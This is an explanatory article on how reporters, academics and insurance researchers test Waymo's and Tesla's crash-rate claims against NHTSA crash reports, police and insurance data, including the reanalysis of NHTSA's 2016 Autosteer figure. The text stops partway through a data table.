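# How journalists and researchers check automakers' safety claims against independent crash data

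## Safety claims and the records that can test them

Companies that sell or operate automated driving systems compile and publish crash statistics, mostly from their own fleets, to show that their systems are safer than human drivers. Reporters, academics and insurance researchers check these statistics against records the companies have less control over: federal crash reports, police files, insurance claims and court documents. Most of this work concerns two American companies. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla sells cars whose Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, FSD for short, steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road.

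Carscoops reported Waymo's current claim in September 2026, in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95 percent.

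In November 2026, Tesla claimed that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), an analyst's newsletter that disputes the claim. In July, Tesla's US figures showed one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD on. Teslas that people drove themselves, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on, had one per 2.2 million miles, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Earlier in the year, Tesla's figure for American drivers as a whole was one per 660,000 miles, based on nearly 5 million major collisions in about 3.3 trillion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

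Tesla and Waymo both compare their system's crash rate with a crash rate for human drivers. Tesla reports miles per crash and Waymo reports crashes per mile, so dividing 1 by either figure converts it to the other form. One collision in 5.5 million miles is 0.18 per million miles, and one in 660,000 miles is about 1.5 per million.

### Crashes, miles and the ratio

The calculation needs only four numbers, as Waymo itself remarks: crashes and miles for the system, and crashes and miles for the humans.

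$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{miles}}\qquad\qquad\text{rate ratio}=\frac{\text{system crashes}\,/\,\text{system miles}}{\text{human crashes}\,/\,\text{human miles}}$$

Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in 20 million miles, and human drivers in the same city have 2,000 crashes in 1 billion miles. The fleet's rate is 0.5 per million miles and the human rate is 2 per million. The rate ratio is 0.25, so the company can advertise 75 percent fewer crashes.

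Now suppose the company counted only crashes that set off an airbag, while the human figure includes every tow-away crash, meaning one after which a truck towed a vehicle away. Suppose also that only 800 of those 2,000 tow-away crashes set off an airbag. Both counts are accurate, but they cover different kinds of crashes. When only airbag crashes are counted on both sides, the human rate is 0.8 per million miles, the ratio rises to 0.625, and the advantage falls by half, to 37.5 percent.

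The miles matter just as much. If the fleet drove 10 million miles instead of 20 million, its crash rate is twice as high. And if it drove its 20 million miles on quiet highways while the human drivers' billion miles include city junctions, the comparison can mislead even if all four numbers are correct.

Company and police records also miss some crashes, and these omissions skew the ratio in opposite directions. Adding five fleet crashes that never reached the company's servers would raise the original ratio from 0.25 to 0.375. If half of the human drivers' crashes were never reported to the police, the correct ratio would be 0.125.

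Chance also affects crash counts. A fleet that had 10 crashes might, with slightly different luck, have had 6 or 15. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of 10 runs from about 5 to about 18, which in this example puts the ratio between 0.12 and 0.46. Waymo's headline claim depends on an even smaller count. Its published differences imply about 3 serious crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 58. The same interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be as low as about 85 percent. That is still a large reduction, so chance alone is not enough to overturn Waymo's claim, and a challenge would have to find fault with the benchmark or the records.

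The result also depends heavily on which human drivers FSD is compared with. The July figure for FSD gives a ratio of 0.12, or 88 percent fewer major collisions, when compared with Tesla's national average, and 0.40, or 60 percent fewer, when compared with people driving Teslas with the active safety features on. Both comparisons use the same FSD crashes and miles.

### Who is driving

The two claims have the same form but are about different kinds of driver. SAE International, a professional body for engineers, defines levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, paraphrases them in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the human must stay fully engaged throughout. At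 Level 3, the car drives itself in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to be ready within set areas and conditions, and a Level 5 system wouldn't need one anywhere. NHTSA classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems.

Waymo's taxis are Level 4 (driverless), while Tesla's FSD is Level 2 (driver assistance). Tesla confirms FSD's level in *Article 39*, a dossier it assembled to win approval for FSD in Europe, and correctly adds that the level reflects who is responsible for the driving, not how capable the technology is. In the dossier, Tesla also attributes FSD's low collision rates to a combination of factors, including the driver's ability to take over and the in-car monitoring that keeps the driver attentive.

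When FSD heads for a barrier and the owner grabs the wheel in time, no crash occurs and none is counted. FSD's crash rate therefore measures the human and the machine together, not how the machine would do alone. The pair could in principle do worse than an unassisted driver, if supervising makes people inattentive. The fair question about FSD is whether drivers crash less with it than without it, whereas for Waymo it is whether the machine crashes less than human drivers do.

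(Tesla also runs a small driverless taxi service on a modified version of FSD. By Motorhead's account it had logged nearly 2 million miles without anyone supervising from inside the car by September 2026, less than one percent of Waymo's total. Its record is separate from that of the cars Tesla sells.)

### What each set of records contains

Company telemetry is the data that a car sends to its maker over the mobile network. A Tesla normally sends a message automatically when a crash is violent enough to fire the airbags, so nobody has to file a report. Telemetry is fast and records miles as well as crashes, but outsiders see only the totals that the company publishes. Tesla itself says that poor cellular coverage or damage to the communication hardware can keep an event from reaching the company, as the Office of Senator Markey (2026) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA. The most violent crashes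 are probably the most likely to destroy that hardware. Tesla must also decide which crashes to attribute to FSD, and it counts those in which FSD was on at impact or at some point in the five seconds before.

Waymo's cars also produce telemetry, but Waymo takes the crash counts on its safety page from its filings with NHTSA. It publishes the report numbers, so anyone can look up the crashes and recount them. It requests police reports to confirm which injuries were serious. The mileage figures still come from the company itself.

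Police reports are the main source of crash data on human drivers. An officer writes one after attending a crash or hearing of it from a driver, and each state collects the reports in a database. The law usually requires a report when someone is injured or damage reaches about $1,000. Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the databases of California, Arizona and Texas to build a benchmark of human drivers for a study of Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes some of the gaps in police data. The data typically exclude crashes on private property, such as parking lots, and California's records often lack coordinates, so the researchers had to match place names to maps.

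Unreported crashes are a much bigger gap in the data. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries, figures that both Waymo and Tesla quote. One reason, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, is that drivers in minor collisions want to avoid higher insurance premiums. The correction is simple in principle. If 32 percent of injury crashes are missing, the recorded number is 68 percent of the true one, so dividing by 0.68 corrects it, raising it by almost half. Waymo applies a 32 percent correction to its benchmark for injury crashes of any severity, but not to those for serious-injury or airbag crashes. It concedes that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

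NHTSA also keeps national files. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a nationwide sample of police-reported crashes, from which the agency estimates national totals. It has all the gaps of the police reports, plus sampling error. About 72 percent of its crashes in 2023 involved only property damage, which Tesla notes in explaining why it bases its national average on the Crash Investigation Sampling System instead. That file samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a full count of traffic deaths rather than a sample, and it misses very few fatal crashes on public roads. But deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before comparing it with FARS is much help. For the number of miles driven by humans, researchers use the Federal Highway Administration's yearly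 estimates of the distance that all vehicles travel.

An insurance claim begins when somebody asks an insurer to pay. Claims data therefore include some dents that the police never see, but leave out those that drivers settle between themselves or pay for out of pocket. Insurers own the files, and Teoh and colleagues list limited access among the weaknesses of such data, along with coverage of only a given period and place.

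The event data recorder is a small memory in the car that saves a few seconds of data about speed, braking, throttle and seat belts when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes suddenly. It can show what one car did in one crash, but it sends nothing to a central database, and an outsider usually needs the owner's consent or a court order to read it. The standard data are physical measurements, so investigators may still need the automaker's logs to learn whether driver assistance was on.

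### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order (SGO) requiring carmakers and robotaxi operators to report crashes involving automation. According to the agency's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it previously had few timely sources on such crashes, and they were inconsistent across manufacturers. The SGO now names 106 companies. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates that it will receive about 3,700 crash reports a year on driver assistance and about 5,400 on automated driving systems.

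A company must report when its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts too. The crash must have happened on a public road in the United States, and what the company owes then depends on the outcome and on the type of system. These are the rules in force since June 16, 2025:

| Outcome | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
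|---|---|---|
| A death, or anyone taken to a hospital for treatment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow-away of any vehicle | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
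| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month, but only if the automated vehicle was alone in the crash or struck something |

The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. NHTSA counts a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit as notice, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

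Even so, a company cannot report a crash it does not know about. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some can transmit little or no data. NHTSA warns that a carmaker may file more reports than another simply because it has better telemetry. A ranking of carmakers by number of reports would therefore partly reflect how well their cars transmit data. Robotaxi operators run their own fleets, and their cars carry many sensors, so their reports are generally quicker and more detailed.

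Each report gives the model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, the worst injury and a short narrative. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and two other fields confidential, and Tesla regularly does. NHTSA posts the files every month, largely as the companies submitted them, and the data need cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from the reports on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and had 977 separate incidents after removing updates and duplicates. In some older reports, companies had also entered a driver-assistance system as an automated one, or the reverse.

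NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest amendment kept the order's structure but loosened its terms, although some observers had expected the new administration to scrap the order, as the law firm Sidley recalls in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency dropped the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes and a separate ten-day report, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025). Companies no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and two companies no longer both report the same crash unless they have different information about it.

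Two of the changes affect crash counts over time. Earlier versions listed a tow-away among the triggers for an urgent report, but the 2025 version keeps that trigger only for automated driving systems. If a car on FSD is towed after a crash with no airbag deployment, no trip to the hospital and no pedestrian or cyclist struck, its maker no longer has to tell NHTSA. The other change is a $1,000 damage threshold. Robotaxi operators used to report practically any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage. NHTSA meant the threshold to filter out many of the cases in which another vehicle bumps a stationary robotaxi. The new rule brings the SGO closer to what police record about human drivers, which makes comparison easier. But a robotaxi fleet that drove exactly as before would show fewer reported crashes per mile after June 2025.

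Consumer Reports, the product-testing nonprofit, welcomed the decision to keep the crash reporting order but criticized the new exemptions and the lack of any serious remedy for underreporting by companies (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025).

Much of the frustration with the SGO comes from people using it for something other than its purpose, which is to help NHTSA find defects. A cluster of similar crashes can prompt an investigation and then a recall, so the agency needs prompt reports of individual crashes, even incomplete ones. When commenters in 2026 asked for more data, including miles driven, NHTSA declined. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" and said that the program was not currently meant to support like-for-like scorecards of different technologies. The agency can demand mileage once it has opened an investigation,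 but the public files contain none. The SGO can therefore supply the crash count needed to calculate a system's crash rate, but not the mileage. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the argument over what data to collect.

### Who does the checking

People compile these records for different reasons. Newsrooms have the staff to interview former employees and pull court files. The senators' letter about Tesla draws heavily on an investigation that Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy published at Reuters in May 2026. Trade reporters tend to follow a single dataset for years, as Fred Lambert of the electric-car site Electrek does with deaths. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) covers both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Academics mostly challenge the methods. Philip Koopman, a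 specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, read the fine print of Tesla's November 2025 report and dismissed the report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Independent statisticians usually rework figures that others have published.

The insurer-funded institutes have the most experience with crash data, which they have long used to evaluate ordinary safety equipment. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have an interest in accurate findings, whether good or bad for automakers. IIHS has been fairly favorable toward Waymo, and its research chief, David Zuby, appears on Waymo's safety page praising the company for releasing its mileage.

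Investors also check automakers' safety claims. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, gain from damaging findings about Tesla, and shareholders gain from flattering ones. That is a reason to treat their findings with care, but little reason to ignore them, since the companies' own analysts have a stake too. Findings are easier to check when they rely on public data. The newsletter Motorhead takes its crash counts from the SGO data on NHTSA's website, so readers who distrust it can download the same rows and recount them. Nobody outside Tesla can do the same with the company's telemetry.

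## Counting the same kind of crash on both sides

Tesla has compared crashes in its cars with those of American drivers in general since 2018, but the two sides have never covered quite the same kind of crash. Tesla has changed both its definition of a crash and its human benchmark, so an objection to one version of the comparison may not apply to the next.

### The early reports

Tesla's first quarterly report, on Autopilot, covered July to September 2018. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla touts Autopilot's safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans*, Tesla recorded one "crash or near miss" per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million miles without it. It compared these figures with NHTSA data showing one crash per 492,000 miles for all driving in the United States. Autopilot users appeared to drive almost seven times as far between crashes as the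 average driver. Statisticians objected that Tesla's owners, their cars and the highways where they used Autopilot were not typical.

The words "near miss" made the figure hard to interpret. NHTSA doesn't count near misses, so including them would have made Tesla look worse than it was, though there were probably few of them. In January 2023 Tesla removed events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed from its old reports, along with double counts and faulty mileage records. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the numbers before and after. The Autopilot rate for that first quarter changed by only 0.3 percent. Other quarters changed more, ranging from an 11 percent decrease to a 13 percent increase, with an average decrease of 3.6 percent.

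In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla defined its threshold more precisely, counting a crash when an airbag or another "active restraint" deployed, which in practice meant nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. By that measure, cars on Autopilot had 0.2 accidents per million miles, against a US average of 2.0. Tesla argued that the comparison was, if anything, unfair to itself, because by some estimates as many as half of all crashes never enter police records. But Tesla also explained that the missing crashes are mostly fender benders, which rarely deploy an airbag, so adding them to the US average would have made the two figures even less comparable.

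NHTSA later published a number that shows how large the mismatch was. When it closed its main investigation of Autopilot, it reviewed its national crash files for 2021 and found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes include an airbag deployment, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). As a rough illustration, 18 percent of Tesla's 2.0 is 0.36 per million miles. Autopilot's advantage in 2020 would then have been less than twofold, where Tesla claimed about ninefold. (The units differed too, but in the other direction. The 2018 benchmark counts a two-car crash once, while Tesla counts each of its own cars that crashes. Counting each vehicle's part in a crash separately, as a crash involvement, would raise the human rate and give Tesla back some of its lead.)

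The 2023 revision also produced a puzzle on the manual side, which Goodall could not resolve. Tesla had originally published separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, and the revision merged them. The merged rate should lie between the two old ones, nearer to the group with more miles. In the second quarter of 2020 the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 64.1 without, and the merged rate was 61.3. The share of miles driven with the features on would then be

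$$\frac{64.1-61.3}{64.1-44.1}=0.14$$

or 14 percent. Yet automatic emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive in a Tesla, and a survey of various makes at service departments found that owners had left 93 percent of such systems on. In most other quarters the merged rate was higher than both of the old ones, which is impossible for an average of the two unless Tesla also reclassified or dropped some data.

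The revision made Autopilot look better. In that quarter, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had crashed twice as often per mile as cars on Autopilot. In the revised figures, manually driven Teslas as a whole crashed 3.1 times as often. Goodall considered several explanations, including unreported data and an unusual definition of "with active safety features", and concluded that only Tesla could say which was right. Figures that Tesla has since published make the 14 percent look even stranger. In 2025, cars without the features accounted for less than 1 percent of manually driven Tesla miles in North America. Their share was surely higher in 2020, but it is hard to believe that it was 86 percent.

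### From the sensor to the published figure

In November 2025 Tesla published a web page with separate figures for FSD. O'Kane (2025) noted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* that Tesla was disclosing its definitions for the first time. Tesla had used the airbag criterion before, but the categories "major" and "minor" were new.

Tesla counts collisions using sensors in the car that measure how abruptly its speed changes. It takes its definition of a collision from a federal rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR 563.5. A collision is major if it fires an airbag or any other restraint that works only once, such as the small explosive charge that tightens a seat belt. It is minor if nothing fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A car that hits a parked car of the same weight at 10 mph loses roughly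 5 mph, so Tesla leaves out most parking-lot bumps.

The threshold can also miss crashes that kill pedestrians. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys or the car then hits something else, the crash counts as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian dies. In explaining why it doesn't use the federal count of fatal crashes, Tesla writes that the count includes some incidents without a deployment and some that are difficult to detect, depending on what the car hit. The human benchmark also leaves out many pedestrian deaths, because the car often doesn't need a tow. The omission may therefore not distort the ratio much, but the ratio can't serve as evidence about pedestrian safety.

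When a car reports a collision, Tesla counts it as an FSD collision if the system was on in the previous five seconds, whoever was at fault. It then divides twelve months of miles by twelve months of collisions. Drive Tesla Canada reported that in February 2026 the twelve-month totals for the United States and Canada were 830 major collisions and about 4.4 billion miles, or one major collision per 5.3 million miles.

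For the human side, Tesla takes the government's estimate of all miles driven in the United States and divides it by the number of vehicles in crashes covered by the Crash Investigation Sampling System, the federal sample of tow-away crashes. This gives the "US average" for major collisions. The figures of November 2025, as Hawkins reported in *Tesla is getting better about reporting FSD crash data* and O'Kane gave them, were:

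| Miles per collision | FSD | "US average" | FSD advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, all roads | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 times |
| Minor, all roads | 1.5 million | 229,000 | 6.6 times |
| Major, off the highway | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 times |
| Minor, off the highway | 986,000 | 178,000 | 5.5 times |

Of the four figures for human drivers, only the 699,000 comes from government data alone. The federal sample contains no minor collisions and no comparable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla estimated the other three using data from its own manually driven cars. If those cars have about three minor collisions for every major one, Tesla assumes that American drivers in general do too.

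The dossier that Tesla prepared for European regulators reports that from January to October 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 major collisions in North America and about 38,600 minor ones, a ratio of 3.05. Tesla's benchmarks for human drivers, 699,000 miles per major collision and 229,000 miles per minor one, have the same ratio. The claim about minor collisions is therefore not independent evidence for the claim about major ones. If Tesla has overstated the human rate for major collisions, it has overstated the rate for minor ones by the same factor.

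Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, credited the new method with separating highways from other roads, which was "a good start", and with counting crashes regardless of blame, which was good practice for a claim about outcomes. But Koopman thought the report still had too many flaws to support a useful conclusion about FSD. Koopman wrote that a fair comparison of FSD on and off in similar conditions might or might not show that FSD was more dangerous.

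### Airbags on one side, tow trucks on the other

One flaw on Koopman's list was how Tesla counts crashes in which a car is towed but no airbag deploys. Tesla leaves these crashes out of its own major collisions but includes them in the human benchmark, and Koopman could find no adjustment for the difference. Six months later, in May 2026, Reuters published an estimate of the size of the difference.

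Reuters examined a claim that Tesla's executives had repeated for much of 2025. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, told investors in July that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, repeated the claim at the shareholders' meeting in November. The figure covered Autopilot as well as FSD. Autopilot users drive mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so including them raised the figure. InsideEVs reported in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that Autopilot crashes per mile had already risen for three quarters in a row and that Tesla's claim had fallen from ten times to nine.

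Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on all tow-away crashes, although the same data show which of those crashes involved airbag deployment. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes on both sides. The tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it.

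Benedetti warned against concluding that FSD is three times safer than the average driver. The recalculation corrected one error but not the others. Teslas are much newer than the average American car, for instance, and their drivers choose when to switch the system on. Reuters asked eleven researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the results misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

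Tesla had dropped Autopilot from the figures by then but kept the airbag comparison, so the same correction should apply to the sevenfold claim. Benedetti didn't publish a figure for that claim, and what follows is only an illustration. Going from ten to three means dividing by about 3.3:

$$\frac{5.1\text{ million}}{699{,}000}\approx 7.3\qquad\qquad\frac{7.3}{3.3}\approx 2.2$$

By this estimate, the average American driver has an airbag crash about every 2.3 million miles, not every 699,000. Tesla could then advertise 55 percent fewer major collisions, instead of the 86 percent its own figures gave. Reuters reported Benedetti's result only as "about three", so the corrected advantage could be anywhere from about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold. The ninefold claim of November 2026 would shrink to a little under threefold if Tesla still uses the same benchmark.

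The human benchmark may also count more vehicles per crash than Tesla's own tally does. Tesla says the benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. If two cars collide and one is towed while the other is driven home with a dented door, the benchmark counts two major collisions. Tesla's tally includes a collision only when the Tesla's own restraints deploy. A proper match would count only vehicles whose own airbags deployed, on both sides.

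Tesla's comparison of FSD with its own manually driven cars avoids both problems, because the same sensors apply the same threshold to both groups. In the February figures it gives FSD an advantage of 2.4 times (5.3 million miles per major collision against 2.2 million with active safety features on). Tesla calls this the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison, and on the definition of a crash it is right. It comes out close to the illustrative 2.2 above, which suggests that the factor of 3.3 is about the right size. (One number fits badly. Tesla's oldest cars, built without active safety features, had one major collision per 855,000 miles. If the corrected benchmark is right, they crash well over twice as often as the average American car. Either that small group is unusual or the correction goes somewhat too far.)

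Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample as its benchmark because, of the federal files, it is the closest in severity to an airbag crash. It also says that it kept filtering to a minimum because any adjustment can introduce bias, and concedes that the remaining assumptions may push the average up or down. In Tesla's view, the national average only reinforces what the comparison within its own fleet already shows.

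The choice of file is reasonable. But Tesla rejected the police-report sample because too many of its crashes were mild, and the same objection applies to tow-away crashes in which no airbag deployed. One more filter would have removed them, and it could not have biased the result as much as keeping them does. The national average also supplied the sevenfold figure that Tesla advertised, so it did more than reinforce the other comparison.

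Tesla has a stronger reason for using airbag deployments at all. Its cars report crashes automatically, and a sensor can detect a deployment but not an injury. Tesla calls deployments a reliable proxy for severity. It says that drivers report injuries inconsistently and that privacy laws prevent it from getting medical information. Koopman replies that Tesla must report injuries and deaths to NHTSA anyway. He says it could also count the lawsuits against it or sample claims handled by its own insurance business.

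### Five seconds or thirty

A driver who sees FSD heading into danger will usually take over, which switches the system off. If Tesla counted only crashes with FSD on at the moment of impact, it would miss many that FSD had caused. The five-second rule therefore also counts crashes in which FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says the rule allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control, and covers crashes in which the system disengages by itself just before impact. In its Autopilot reports, Tesla presented the rule as a way to keep its statistics conservative.

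NHTSA's crash reporting order uses a 30-second window. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. Koopman argues that drivers facing an unexpected danger can take much longer than five seconds to perceive it and respond, so the five-second window leaves out some crashes to which FSD contributed. That lowers FSD's published crash rate. The omitted crashes are presumably counted under manual driving, but they would hardly change that total of more than 16,000 major collisions.

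Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes fall between five and 30 seconds. The best public clue comes from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, which studied 55 crashes where the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. If the other 12 took longer, a five-second rule applied to the steering would miss about a fifth of these crashes. The share for FSD could be quite different, because these crashes were all of one type, involved an older system, and came from cases that NHTSA had not chosen at random.

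Even so, a longer window probably wouldn't erase FSD's lead. At the rate of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, FSD would have had 2,000 major collisions in its 4.4 billion miles. Tesla counted 830, so the extra 25 seconds would have to add another 1,170 to close the gap. If they added a fifth of Tesla's count, FSD would go 4.4 million miles between major collisions instead of 5.3 million.

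A 30-second cut-off isn't right for a crash rate either, because it includes some crashes that have nothing to do with the system. For example, a driver might switch FSD off, turn into a side street and hit another car 20 seconds later. NHTSA uses the order to look for defects, so it prefers to collect too many crashes and sort them afterwards. It would be sensible for Tesla, which has the data, to publish the count at several cut-offs so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

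### Crashes that never reach the company

Tesla can count only the crashes it hears about, and a car with no mobile signal or a broken antenna can't report one. During its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that the cars had not reported to Tesla. It concluded that Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one, and that these gaps leave the true crash rate uncertain. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because of damage to the car.

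A crash alert that reaches Tesla may not show whether Autopilot was active. In a description of its method that InsideEVs quoted in *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, Tesla wrote that an alert "may include" this data. It did not explain how it classified alerts without it.

Missing crashes make Tesla look safer compared with the national average, because police can record a wrecked car whether or not its antenna works. The effect is less clear when FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas, which use the same antennas and networks. If the same share of crashes goes missing from both groups, the ratio of their crash rates stays the same. FSD would look safer than it is only if its crashes were more likely to go unreported. That is possible, since its users drive a larger share of their miles on highways, where speeds are higher and crashes more violent.

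No one has published how many crashes go unreported because the car couldn't send a message. The share may well be small for major collisions as a whole, because most cars whose airbags fire can still send one. If a tenth of FSD's major collisions had gone unreported, the true figure would be about 4.8 million miles per collision instead of 5.3 million. The missing reports could matter far more for deaths. Fatal crashes are the most likely to destroy the antenna, and they are such a small part of the total that Tesla could miss a large share of them without visibly changing its headline figure.

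The collision counts in Tesla's European dossier have had some outside scrutiny. The dossier became public in early September 2026, when Tesla was seeking approval in the European Union, as Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. They checked whether Tesla had assigned each collision to the right kind of driving, removed duplicates and compared the collisions with the cars' telemetry. For cars with Tesla's newer computer, they counted 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles on FSD from January to October 2025, or one per 5 million miles, close to the figure that Tesla advertised that November. An audit like this can catch collisions that Tesla misclassified, but it can't find those that the cars never reported unless the auditors also search police files,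 insurance claims or lawsuits. Tesla doesn't list any of those searches among the checks.

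## Finding out how many miles were driven

Even a complete crash count doesn't measure risk unless it is divided by the distance driven. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes to NHTSA and another reports 20. If the first drove 200 million miles and the second 10 million, the first has 0.5 crashes per million miles and the second has 2, four times the rate. The public crash files contain neither mileage nor fleet sizes, and NHTSA warns readers about comparing crash counts without them. The companies have the mileage data, as NHTSA noted when it first released the crash data in 2022, and IIHS has asked the agency to make them report it.

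NHTSA did obtain mileage for a defect investigation in 2016, and the result became one of the best-known statistics about Autopilot.

### The "almost 40 percent" claim

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S, on Autopilot, hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. NHTSA investigated and closed the case on January 19, 2017, without finding a defect. In its closing report, NHTSA compared crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla had released Autopilot in October 2015, and many existing cars got it through a software update, so they had already been driven some miles without it. NHTSA counted crashes in which an airbag deployed and found about 1.3 per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after. It wrote that the rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent".

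Two footnotes limited the finding. According to one, only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation. According to the other, the rates covered all miles, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, so even a driver who never switched Autosteer on would have counted toward the "after" rate. NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileages, so nobody outside the agency could check the rates or calculate a margin of error.

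Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the figure the same day. In March 2018, after Walter Huang died in California in a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla said the US government had found that the first version of Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that NHTSA contradicted this in May, saying it had made only a "cursory comparison" and had not assessed whether Autosteer worked. The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, since that might have justified a closer look. A rough calculation is enough for that, but it can't support a claim that the system prevents crashes.

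Outsiders had few ways to test the number. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, attempted "crude reverse engineering" from the published text in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2018). Randy Whitfield, who runs Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, requested the data from NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and sued when the agency didn't answer.

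NHTSA then refused the request, arguing that disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position and expose the agency's internal deliberations. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, published by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that often works with Whitfield, recounts the case. In September 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled for neither side but found both arguments weak. The judge wrote that NHTSA's investigator appeared to have simply divided airbag deployments by miles. The agency released the spreadsheet that November, 641 days after Whitfield's request.

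### Three odometer readings

Whitfield published the reanalysis in February 2019, in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before the installation and the first reading after it, along with the latest reading it had for the car. NHTSA used them like this:

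$$\text{miles before}=\text{last reading before installation}$$

$$\text{miles after}=\text{latest reading}-\text{first reading after installation}$$

This works only if the last odometer reading before and the first one after are the same. Otherwise, the calculation leaves out the miles driven between them but still counts all the crashes.

Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before Autosteer is installed and 10,000 miles after, with 10 airbag crashes in each period. The true rate is 1 crash per million miles in both periods, so Autosteer has made no difference. If Tesla's last mileage reading for each car before the installation came at 4,000 miles and its first reading afterwards at 11,000, NHTSA's method counts 4 million miles before and 9 million after. It then calculates 2.5 crashes per million miles before and 1.1 after, so the crash rate seems to have dropped by 56 percent.

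Most of the real records had this problem or a worse one:

| Readings around the installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
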